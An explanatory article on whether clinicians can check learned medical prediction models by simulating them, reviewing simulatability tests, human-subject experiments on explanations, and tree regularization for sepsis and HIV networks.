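# Can clinicians check a learned model by reading its explanation? Simulatability as a test of interpretability in medicine

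## What it means to check a clinical model by reading it

Simulatability is the degree to which a person can work out a model's output from the input and either the model itself or an explanation of it. It matters in medicine because researchers have proposed expert review as a safety check for models learned from patient records. In expert review, a clinician reads what the model has learned and objects to anything that makes no medical sense. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), a paper on training neural networks that small decision trees can imitate, claims that simulatability lets clinicians audit predictions easily.

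The models in question are clinical prediction models. They take facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood pressure, and return the probability that the patient has a disease or will come to some harm. Computer scientists call these facts features. In a learned model, an algorithm sets the details, using the records of many past patients and what happened to each of them. It adjusts the model until the predictions fit those outcomes. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report over 600 models for predicting the course of covid-19 alone, though hospitals routinely use very few prediction models of any kind.

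Hospitals do use the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-record company Epic Systems. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were running the second version in August 2025. At the four health systems in the study, the software recalculated every patient's score every 15 minutes.

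### Why a good score does not settle the matter

Developers judge a model mainly by testing it on patients whose records they held out of training. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

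A held-out test is good at catching overfitting, where a model has fitted accidents of the patients in the training set, because new patients do not share those accidents. It cannot catch a model's reliance on a pattern found throughout the hospital's records. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers typically make the training and test sets by splitting one pool of records at random, so whatever holds in one holds in the other. Collins and colleagues call "independent" a misnomer for such a test set. In a toy example from the later magazine version of Lipton's paper, the only orange objects in a set of photographs are basketballs. A classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it will still do well on the held-out photographs.

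A model can perform much worse on data from another site. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained ordinary models on X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge notes. The average AUROC was 0.87 on held-out patients from the same dataset and 0.68 on data from another site. To find out how much of the first score came from quirks of data collection, they shuffled the contents of every record, so that an X-ray became scattered grey dots that no doctor could read, and trained new models on the result. Those models still averaged 0.73 on shuffled data from the same dataset, but 0.52, close to chance, on shuffled data from elsewhere. The original datasets therefore held predictive information besides signs of the disease, and most of it did not carry over to other sites. The method gives a rough forecast of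 a model's score at another site. For heart tracings, it predicted 0.52, but the actual score was 0.70.

The performance of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model dropped in the same way. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled three outside studies with a total of 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Wong and colleagues list several likely causes, including the model's use of antibiotics as predictors. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

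Testing the model at other hospitals, which statisticians call external validation, is a good remedy, and reading the model is no substitute for it. But external validation covers only the places and years tested, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that nobody can declare a model valid once and for all. It also misses faults that are the same at every hospital.

### Spurious and confounded patterns

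Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which ward patients will suddenly get worse within two days. Its doctors order a lactate test (a blood test that can show that tissues are short of oxygen) at night only when a patient worries them, so having a night-time result predicts decline, whatever the result is. The hospital also has a specialist nurse see every patient with diabetes each morning. The nurse catches problems early, but the records don't include the visits, so diabetes predicts a lower risk of getting worse. Both patterns are real in the records and raise the model's score on held-out patients.

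A spurious pattern is an association that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. The lactate pattern is spurious if the model moves to a hospital that runs the test on every patient every night. *Toward universal representations of the living* uses a similar example, an early-warning model that does very well in its own hospital by relying on how staff order laboratory tests. Researchers call a spurious pattern a shortcut when it lets a model score well without using the disease itself, as a marker on an X-ray can.

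The diabetes pattern is confounded, meaning that a factor missing from the model's data, here the nurse, produces it. The two categories overlap, since the night doctors' worry is also missing from the data, but the two patterns fail under different conditions. The lactate pattern fails when the model is used at another hospital. The diabetes pattern could hold at fifty hospitals that all send the nurse, and the model could pass external validation at all of them. The pattern fails when somebody acts on it, for example by using low predicted risk to decide which patients the nurse can skip.

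*From algorithms to action* explains that an outcome model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming that doctors keep making the same treatment decisions as before. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of covid-19 models, calls the consequence a "prediction paradox", in which a prediction changes behaviour in a way that makes the prediction wrong. The standard real example is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

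Statisticians use "spurious" more widely, for any association that is not causal, whether it comes from chance or from a third variable. That definition is too broad for judging prediction models. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both and neither causes the other, but a model could still predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night. In their survey of machine-learning papers, very few researchers relied on the causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a pattern because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not use it, or it did harm.

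A clinician reading a model is well placed to judge whether a pattern is relevant and whether a doctor would use it, but the hospital needs to know whether the pattern will fail on new patients or hurt them. The clinician's review is useful to the extent that these judgments predict such failure or harm.

### Reading the model, or reading about it

Clinicians can read some models directly, such as a short decision tree or a risk score that a doctor adds up from a few small numbers, so these models need no separate explanation. Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models*, give risk scores as their example of a model that clinicians can run in their heads. A large neural network needs a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. This may be a heat map laid over an image, a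 list of the features that counted most, or a stand-in model, which is a small, readable model trained to copy the complex model's predictions. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, point out that a stand-in is only a proxy, and that the simpler it is, the less accurately it tends to copy.

Of Epic's two sepsis models, only the first has a readable form. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The second adds up the outputs of many decision trees built one after another. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the second model did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. The difference can't be attributed to readability alone, because Epic also fixed earlier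 faults in the method and each site tuned the new model to its own patients. Imrie and colleagues think that opaque models predict better in some circumstances, "although this is far from always the case". Both Epic models are proprietary, and the first model's readable form doesn't help clinicians who can't see it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the whole model, and might show that breathing rate matters most across all patients. A local explanation covers one prediction, and might show that oxygen level mattered most for one patient. A popular local method called LIME makes small changes to one patient's values, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sum describes how the model behaves for patients very like this one, but may not hold for others. Lipton raises the same problem with heat maps, which may look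 very different after a single pixel changes. A doctor deciding whether to believe an alert wants a local explanation, while a committee checking the model for bad patterns before the hospital starts using it needs a global one.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton found that people who call a model transparent may mean any of three things. Simulatability, in his strict sense, applies to the entire model. A person should be able to take the input data and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning, as when one branch of a tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with unnamed or heavily processed features does not meet this requirement. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure.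 Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Algorithmic transparency helps the clinician least of the three, because a proof that training has one solution does not show whether that solution treats diabetes as protective. Simulatability and decomposability both matter for the check, and a model can have one without the other. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's scheme, counts models built from a separate curve for each feature as decomposable even where the computation is complex. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that full simulatability is rare in practice because models quickly become too large for a person to hold in short-term memory.

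Lipton admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is so limited that the candidates can span only several orders of magnitude. He also observes, more usefully, that a large model may need only a short calculation for each prediction. A full tree that asks each patient ten yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 endpoints. With twenty questions per patient, it has more than a million endpoints, so nobody could read the whole tree, though running it for one patient is still easy. A linear model with 500 features is tedious both to read and to run by hand, since every prediction takes 500 multiplications.

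A neural network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven adjustable numbers. A patient person could run it with a pocket calculator, though they might not know what the two hidden units stand for. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature in the sense that a person can work through them, since a deep tree or a linear model with very many features can be less transparent than a compact network. But the count of adjustable numbers grows quickly, reaching 661 with twenty inputs and thirty hidden units, and *Beyond Sparsity* regards even a few dozen units as potentially far too many for a person to step through.

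### A tree worked by hand

Suppose the invented hospital's model is a three-question decision tree that predicts a patient's risk of suddenly getting worse within two days.

- Is the breathing rate above 24 a minute? If yes, go to the oxygen question. If no, go to the diabetes question.
- Is the oxygen saturation below 92%? If yes, the risk is 40%. If no, it is 15%.
- Does the patient have diabetes? If yes, the risk is 1%. If no, it is 4%.

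A woman with diabetes is breathing 28 times a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 95%. Her breathing rate is above 24, so the next question in the tree is whether her oxygen saturation is below 92%. It is not, so the tree's output is a 15% risk. Forward simulation is working out this output from the patient's data and the tree. If her oxygen saturation fell to 90% and nothing else changed, the path would be the same until the oxygen question, where the answer would now be yes, and the risk would be 40%. Counterfactual simulation is predicting the output after a stated change, having seen the original output.

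Someone could get both answers right without seeing the diabetes question, because this patient's path does not pass through it. If her oxygen went back to 95% and her breathing slowed to 20, her path would reach that question and her predicted risk would drop to 1%, compared with 4% for a patient without diabetes. A clinician can find the bad branch in a three-question tree by reading the whole tree. In a tree with a thousand questions, a clinician who checks predictions one patient at a time may not reach it for months.

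### What the check needs

Expert review can protect patients only if four conditions hold. First, the readable version must match the model in use. Second, the reader must be able to run that version by hand. Third, the reader must be able to tell which parts of it are sound. Fourth, the reader's objections must lead to the right corrections.

When a clinician reads the running model itself, the explanation automatically matches the model, as long as the copy is current. Hospitals tune some models, such as Epic's, to their own patients, so a reading done at one hospital may not hold at the next. With a post hoc explanation, someone has to show that it matches the model. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may, deliberately or not, produce misleading but plausible ones. Faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what actually drove the output,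 is therefore distinct from plausibility, which is whether it looks sensible to someone who knows the subject. A clinician reading an explanation can judge its plausibility directly, but not its faithfulness.

Running the model shows the reader what it will predict, but not whether the prediction is sound. The fault in the diabetes branch is easy to catch, because 1% against 4% is the opposite of what a doctor expects, and the doctor will probably ask why. If the nurse's rule had covered patients under 50 instead, the tree would have shown a lower risk for the young. Doctors expect that, so the same fault would have gone unnoticed. A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and reject a weight that is sound. Lipton notes that the weight a linear model puts on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A weight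 that looks absurd by itself may be appropriate given the other variables in the model.

The last requirement gets the least attention. Under European rules, people should be able to contest an algorithm's decision. Lipton argued from this that a useful explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision when they are. He found little published work on interpretability that dealt with this.

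The invented tree shows why this is hard. Suppose the developers delete the diabetes question because the clinician objects to it. If a third of the slower-breathing patients have diabetes, the tree now gives the whole group a risk of 3%, the average of 1% for those with diabetes and 4% for the rest. That is a worse estimate than before for patients without diabetes. For patients with diabetes, it is higher than before but may still be much too low, because the hospital needs to know their risk without the nurse, and every patient with diabetes in its records had the nurse. *From algorithms to action* holds that judging the effect of a new treatment policy takes a causal study design or causal assumptions. The clinician was right about the branch, but neither she nor the developers can work out the correct risk for it from the data they have.

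## How simulatability is measured

To find out whether clinicians can predict a model, a hospital can give them patients' data, ask what the model will output, and count the correct answers. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when that output is medically wrong. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that claims of interpretability largely rested on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed several experiments instead, including forward and counterfactual simulation.

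### The two tests

In forward simulation, the tester runs the model on a set of patients and keeps the outputs hidden. A participant receives one patient's data and an explanation, and writes down what they think the model predicted. The tester repeats this for the other patients and reports the share of answers that match the model's outputs. Many versions begin with practice. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants guessed how a simulated AI had classified 20 charts, each overlaid with a heat map, and learned the answer after every guess. They then classified 20 more without feedback.

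In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, the participant also sees the model's original output and must say what would have to change for the model to give some other output. For the woman with a 15% risk in the invented hospital's tree, the tester might ask what would raise her risk to 40%. The correct answer is an oxygen saturation below 92%.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed this task, so that the tester changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. They preferred this version because it scales better than asking people to invent changes. Researchers still use it. For example, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to language models.

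Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the strongest evidence would come from experts doing the real job, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the model's help, but such experiments take a lot of time and effort. At the other extreme, a researcher can measure a formal property of the model, such as the number of features it uses, without recruiting anybody. They considered this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property matters. Simulation tests fall in between. They ask people to do a simplified task, and those people can be lay volunteers. This makes the tests easier to run, but it also means that the best-known results come from students and online workers, not clinicians.

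### Why a score needs a baseline

A raw score means little by itself. If a model raises an alert for 10 out of 100 ward patients, someone who answers "no alert" every time will match it on 90 of them. The tester needs to know how well people predict the model without the explanation, and the useful measure is the difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a hospital tests two explanations of a model on two groups of doctors, each with its own set of 40 patients. The first group correctly predicts the model's output for 32 patients (80%) with a list of important features, compared with 26 (65%) without it. The second group correctly predicts 34 (85%) with a written summary, compared with 33 (82.5%) without it. The summary has the higher final score, but its gain is only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 15 for the list. The second group's final score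 may be higher because its patients were easier.

Even a large gain is meaningless if the explanation contains the answer. LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum around one case, usually comes with the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees its output for the patient in the question can copy the prediction. Hase and Bansal pointed out that this makes the forward test trivial for many explanation methods, and they counted three earlier studies that had explained and tested the same cases. In their own study, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another. *ConSim* (2025) also withholds explanations of individual cases in its final phase for this reason. Copying is less of a problem in counterfactual tests, because the explanation covers the original case and the question is about the changed one.

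### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that no study had yet isolated the effect of explanations on people's ability to predict a model's behavior. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some returned for a second test with a different method and dataset, which brought the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

The students predicted the outputs of neural networks on two tasks. In one, the networks classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the other, the networks used tabular data (rows of named features, as in a patient record) to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were about 81% accurate on the reviews and 83% on the incomes.

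Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five features with their estimated weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably make the same prediction again.
- The prototype method showed the most similar case from a stored set, along with the features that made it similar.
- The decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that ended by flipping the prediction.
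- The composite method combined the other four.

Unlike the other methods, the prototype method is itself a neural network, which classifies each case by its closest stored example. Students in that group were therefore predicting the output of a different model, though one of similar accuracy.

In the forward test, the students read 16 cases, each with its correct label and the model's prediction. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases without looking back at the first 16. After rereading the original cases with explanations, they predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw each case with its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this once without explanations and once with them.

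Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases so that the model's correct and incorrect predictions of each class appeared equally often. A student who ignored the model and guessed the true label would therefore be right only half the time. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the model's prediction.

The table gives each method's gain in percentage points. The columns for text and tabular data combine results from both tests, and the columns for the two tests combine results from both kinds of data.

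| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold, for LIME on tabular data and for the prototype method in counterfactual tests, were statistically significant. Both estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for the prototype method. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the table's twenty comparisons would still look significant by chance. Some of each gain may also come from practice, because the students saw the same material a second time along with the explanations, and no group saw it again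 without them. Hase and Bansal asked readers to treat the results cautiously and noted that other methods may help by amounts their experiment was too small to detect.

One of their failures shows why an explanation may not help with a changed case. The model had rated a review as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet". In the edited review, that word became "teary" and the model switched to negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so users could not tell from it what the model would do without that word. LIME did no better, because it gave tiny weights to the words that had changed. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct. Similarly, a clinician who reads that a patient's risk is high because of a night-time lactate test cannot tell from that explanation what the risk would be without the test.

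The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict how well they answered. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range was almost the same for the income data. Hase and Bansal acknowledged that this doesn't rule out a modest relationship. But the composite explanations got some of the highest ratings and produced no clear gain, while the prototypes got the lowest ratings on the income data. A hospital that asks clinicians whether an explanation is clear will still have to test whether they can predict the model.

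### Running a model by hand

Hase and Bansal's students inferred a network's behaviour from examples and explanations. The other way to test simulatability is to give people the model itself and ask them to run it, which is closer to Lipton's strict sense of the word. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, did this with 1,000 online participants. They analysed the responses of the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and confirmed having made a real effort.

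Every participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet listing what to multiply and add. The network had a similar worksheet for each layer. The features were called a, b, c and so on, and the data were artificial, so participants couldn't use outside knowledge. After running the model on one input, participants saw a slightly changed input and gave the new output, this time without blanks for repeating the calculation. A guess on any question had a 50% chance of being right.

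| | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The trees were clearly the easiest to simulate. On the original input, people did only slightly better with logistic regression than with the network, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer on the changed input, where answers about the network were no better than guessing. The worksheets and the network pages required a lot of arithmetic, and Slack and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the task.

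Slack and colleagues measured a model's size by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. Each test in a tree takes three operations: fetching the value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. In their example, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32. People took longer on both questions as the operation count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell as the count rose for trees, but not for the other two types of model, perhaps because those covered a narrower range of sizes. Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations, but the only models of that size in the experiment were neural networks, so the difficulty could have come from the type of model rather than its size.

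These participants had everything they needed to answer correctly, and almost a quarter still got a tree wrong. Clinicians might do better with meaningful features and some practice, though they would have less time. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already noted that someone at the bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while someone checking a model for discrimination may be willing to spend hours on it. An explanation that takes half an hour per patient is too slow for a ward, but a committee could spend that long on each of a few test cases.

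### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

For the safety check, a clinician must be able to predict the model's output and also notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 lay participants in total. In three of them, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing when its output was wrong than people who could not.

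The participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants also saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same flats and the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

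People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights were the worst. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights, although on ordinary flats everyone would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

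The researchers also included a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for this flat was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not. This happened again in the second experiment, where the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels. For a less unusual flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, there was no significant difference in either experiment in how far people moved away from the model's price.

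Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested that the weights may have given people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. They also suggested that people may have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, in which case simulating the model well made them worse at correcting it. People who could see the weights were right to expect the model to predict a high price, and their guess was still on the screen when they made their final estimate. People who could not see the weights assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and that mistaken guess may have pulled their final estimate in the right direction.

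The later experiments are consistent with the idea that people overlooked the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the third, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, the researchers dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. People who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the difference. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination, the difference largely disappeared.

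The experiments covered one linear model, one subject and no experts, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not claim that the result would carry over to medicine. They also reported that transparency had helped them design the misleading flat. They could easily see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and finding such a case in a black-box model would have been harder. Their participants, pricing one flat after another, missed the fault that the researchers had found in advance. This is a reason to have a committee read the model before the hospital uses it, rather than rely on each doctor to spot its faults during a shift.

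### Clinicians can agree with a model they do not understand

Slack and colleagues used meaningless features so that participants could not draw on what they already knew. A simulatability test in medicine has to use real features, and a clinician can often work out the diagnosis from them. If the model is accurate, her diagnosis will usually match its output, and she will score well without knowing how it works.

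Suppose a model outputs either alert or no alert and is right for 90% of patients. A doctor who has never seen the model is right for 85% of patients, whether or not the model is right about them. She is asked to predict the model's output and gives her own diagnosis. Her answer matches the model's when both are right (0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%), so she predicts the model correctly for 78% of patients.

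Subtracting a baseline does not fully solve this problem. Suppose the explanation helps the clinician notice a sign she had missed, and her diagnoses improve from 85% to 95% correct. Her agreement with the model rises 8 points to 86%, though she still understands nothing about how the model works. Her better diagnoses are useful, but she could not warn anyone about the model's faults.

A tester can tell the two abilities apart by looking at cases where the model is wrong. On those ten patients, the doctor agrees with the model less often as her diagnoses improve, falling from 15% to 5%, whereas a doctor who understood the model would expect its mistakes. If the tester balances the cases as Hase and Bansal did, so that the model is wrong on half of them, a doctor who relies on her own diagnosis scores 50% both before and after the explanation, with no false gain.

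This works out exactly only because the doctor in the example is equally accurate on both halves. Real models probably often fail on patients who are also hard for doctors. If she were right about only 60% of the patients the model gets wrong, she would match it on the other 40%, and her score on the balanced set would be 62.5%. Reporting separate scores for the cases the model gets right and those it gets wrong is therefore safer. A balanced set also contains far more model errors than a doctor would meet on the ward, so the score does not measure how often she would predict the model correctly in practice.

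Counterfactual questions can separate knowledge of the model from medical knowledge more directly, if the tester changes a feature that the model uses in an unexpected way. In the invented tree, for example, diabetes lowers the predicted risk for patients who breathe more slowly. A doctor relying on medical knowledge would say that diabetes raises the risk, so only someone who has understood the tree will answer correctly. Lowering a patient's oxygen is a poor choice, because any doctor expects that to raise the risk.

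Clinicians may prefer to judge a model by whether it agrees with them. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Clinicians wanted to compare the system's output with their own assessment, for example by rewatching the parts of a video that carried higher risk, rather than receive the technical explanations the developers had expected them to want. This is sensible for a doctor who is accountable for the final decision, but she cannot predict what the system will do with the next infant just because it agreed with her on this one.

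### Tests in medicine

One attempt to use forward simulation in medicine is the Forward Simulatability Score. *Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Models for Clinicians* (Scarpato, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2024) compared scores before and after an explanation phase, which provides a baseline that a raw score lacks. The data covered breast cancer, venous thromboembolism (blood clots in the veins) and migraine. The model, ML-RO, combines a support vector machine, which separates patients into groups by drawing a boundary between them, with a random search for good settings. It predicted better than a decision tree on all three datasets, so choosing the more readable decision tree would have meant losing some accuracy.

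Scarpato and colleagues tried several explanation methods, and one called F4G appeared to be the most effective by this score on two of the three datasets. They report that on one dataset the score showed the limits of the learned model. A poor score may therefore reflect a problem with the model rather than the explanation.

Gains on this score are open to the same doubt as any others in medicine, and testers can resolve it by looking at the model's errors. Clinical models usually make enough errors for this. *Breast Cancer Prognosis Using a Machine Learning Approach* describes a predictor also called ML-RO. On its training data, one version correctly identified 67% of the women whose cancer progressed and 88% of those whose cancer did not, so a tester could use both missed cases and false alarms.

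Simulation tests with clinicians still seem rare in 2025 and 2026. Studies with clinicians often measure something else. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers studies that checked whether explanations contained the evidence clinicians thought significant, asked people to rank models, or compared readers' accuracy before and after AI support. *Clinical XAI*, by Mesinovic and Zhu, reviews 97 studies using categories such as agreement with medical knowledge, expert review and effect on decisions. A model can do well on all of these measures even if no one can predict its next output.

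Developers do not always aim for simulatability either. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit a patient, with healthcare professionals making that decision. CORONET shows how much each feature contributed to its recommendation and where the patient sits among past patients. Its developers say this output does not make the model simulatable.

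Because experiments with people are slow, some researchers have replaced the participants with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained algorithms to take both kinds of test. *WeNLEX* (2026), which generates written explanations for a chest X-ray classifier, used CheXagent, an AI model that handles images and text. CheXagent tried to reproduce the classifier's answers from the explanation alone, from the explanation and the X-ray together, and from the X-ray alone. The X-ray-only test is an essential baseline because CheXagent, like a radiologist, may agree with an accurate classifier just by reading the X-ray correctly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language models used as participants can answer without using the explanation.

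## Small decision trees that stand in for a neural network

Slack and colleagues found that people run decision trees by hand more accurately than they run neural networks. A hospital can therefore keep its network and give clinicians a small tree that copies it. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik developed TREPAN, an early method that fits a tree to a trained network's outputs. But ordinary training rewards a network only for accurate predictions, so its behaviour may be far too complicated for a short tree to copy. The clinician then gets either a faithful tree that is too long to read or a readable tree whose predictions often differ from the network's.

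Some models can be copied exactly by a single decision tree. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result by Vidal and Schiffer for models that combine many trees, as Epic's second sepsis model does. Any such model has a smallest single tree that always gives the same answers, but even that tree may be much too long for a clinician to follow.

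*Beyond Sparsity*, by Wu, Hughes, Parbhoo and colleagues, instead proposes training the network so that a short tree can copy it. Training can end in many different networks that are about equally accurate, and the method, called tree regularization, steers it towards those that are easier to copy.

### The penalty on long trees

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the prediction loss small. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities were from what happened to the patients. Tree regularization adds a second term:

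cost = prediction loss + λ × average path length

The path length is the number of yes-or-no questions a tree asks about one patient. To find the average for a given network, a program takes four steps:

1. It runs the network on the training patients and turns each predicted probability into a yes or a no.
2. It fits a decision tree that predicts those answers, rather than the real outcomes, from the patients' data.
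3. It removes branches that do not help on a separate set of patients.
4. It counts the questions the tree asks about each patient and takes the average.

Training minimizes the loss plus λ times the average path length, so a larger λ gives more weight to keeping the number of questions low. Suppose one network has a loss of 500 and an average path length of 20, and another has a loss of 510 and an average path length of 6. If λ is 0.5, their totals are 510 and 513, so training favors the more accurate network. If λ is 1, the totals are 520 and 516, so it favors the network that is easier to copy with a decision tree.

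In the invented hospital's tree, every patient answers two questions, so the average is 2. The average would also be 2 if 90 out of 100 patients answered one question and the other ten answered 11. *Beyond Sparsity* defends the average because counting all the questions in the tree might penalise an accurate tree that is short for most patients and complicated for a few. That makes sense for a doctor running the tree for one patient. But a committee looking for bad patterns has to read the complicated part too, and the average barely reflects its size.

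### A second network to estimate the length

Training changes a network's weights in small steps, using calculus to find which changes lower the loss. This only works if the loss varies smoothly with the weights, and the path length does not. Most tiny changes leave all the network's yes-or-no predictions the same, so the fitted tree doesn't change and the slope is zero. But when a tiny change flips a prediction, the tree may suddenly gain or lose a branch.

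The researchers got around this by training a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from all of the main network's weights. As the main network trains, a program fits trees to successive versions of it and records their true path lengths, which the second network learns to match. Its estimates vary smoothly, so training can use their slope to adjust the main network's weights.

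The second network had one layer of 25 hidden units and learned from about 100 examples at a time, although the largest sepsis network had 41,400 weights. Because there are few examples early in training, the researchers added some with randomly chosen weights. They also dropped the oldest examples, which go out of date as training continues. Clinicians never see the second network, and the path lengths in the results come from real trees.

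### The sepsis and HIV experiments

The sepsis data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 hourly vital signs and laboratory results over an average of 15 hours per patient. The network predicted five yes-or-no outcomes, including death in hospital and the use of a ventilator. *Beyond Sparsity* lists 7,070 patients for training, 1,769 for validation and 294 for testing, which add up to less than 11,786. The 294 may be a misprint for 2,947, which would make the total correct.

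The HIV data covered 53,236 patients, with 40 features for each period of four to six months. The network predicted 15 outcomes, such as whether treatment suppressed the virus and whether the patient had trouble taking the drugs as directed. Both experiments used a recurrent network, which processes a patient's records in order and updates a summary of them at each time step.

The researchers compared tree regularization with two standard penalties that keep a network's weights small. For sepsis outcomes, tree regularization raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths of 2 to 10. For HIV, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15 for predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and 0.03 to 0.05 at path lengths of 19 to 25 for predicting trouble taking the drugs. On the second HIV task, every method did badly with shorter trees. A longer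 follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), gives the sepsis gains as 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths of 20 to 30. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, so it is unclear how short the trees were when the gains appeared.

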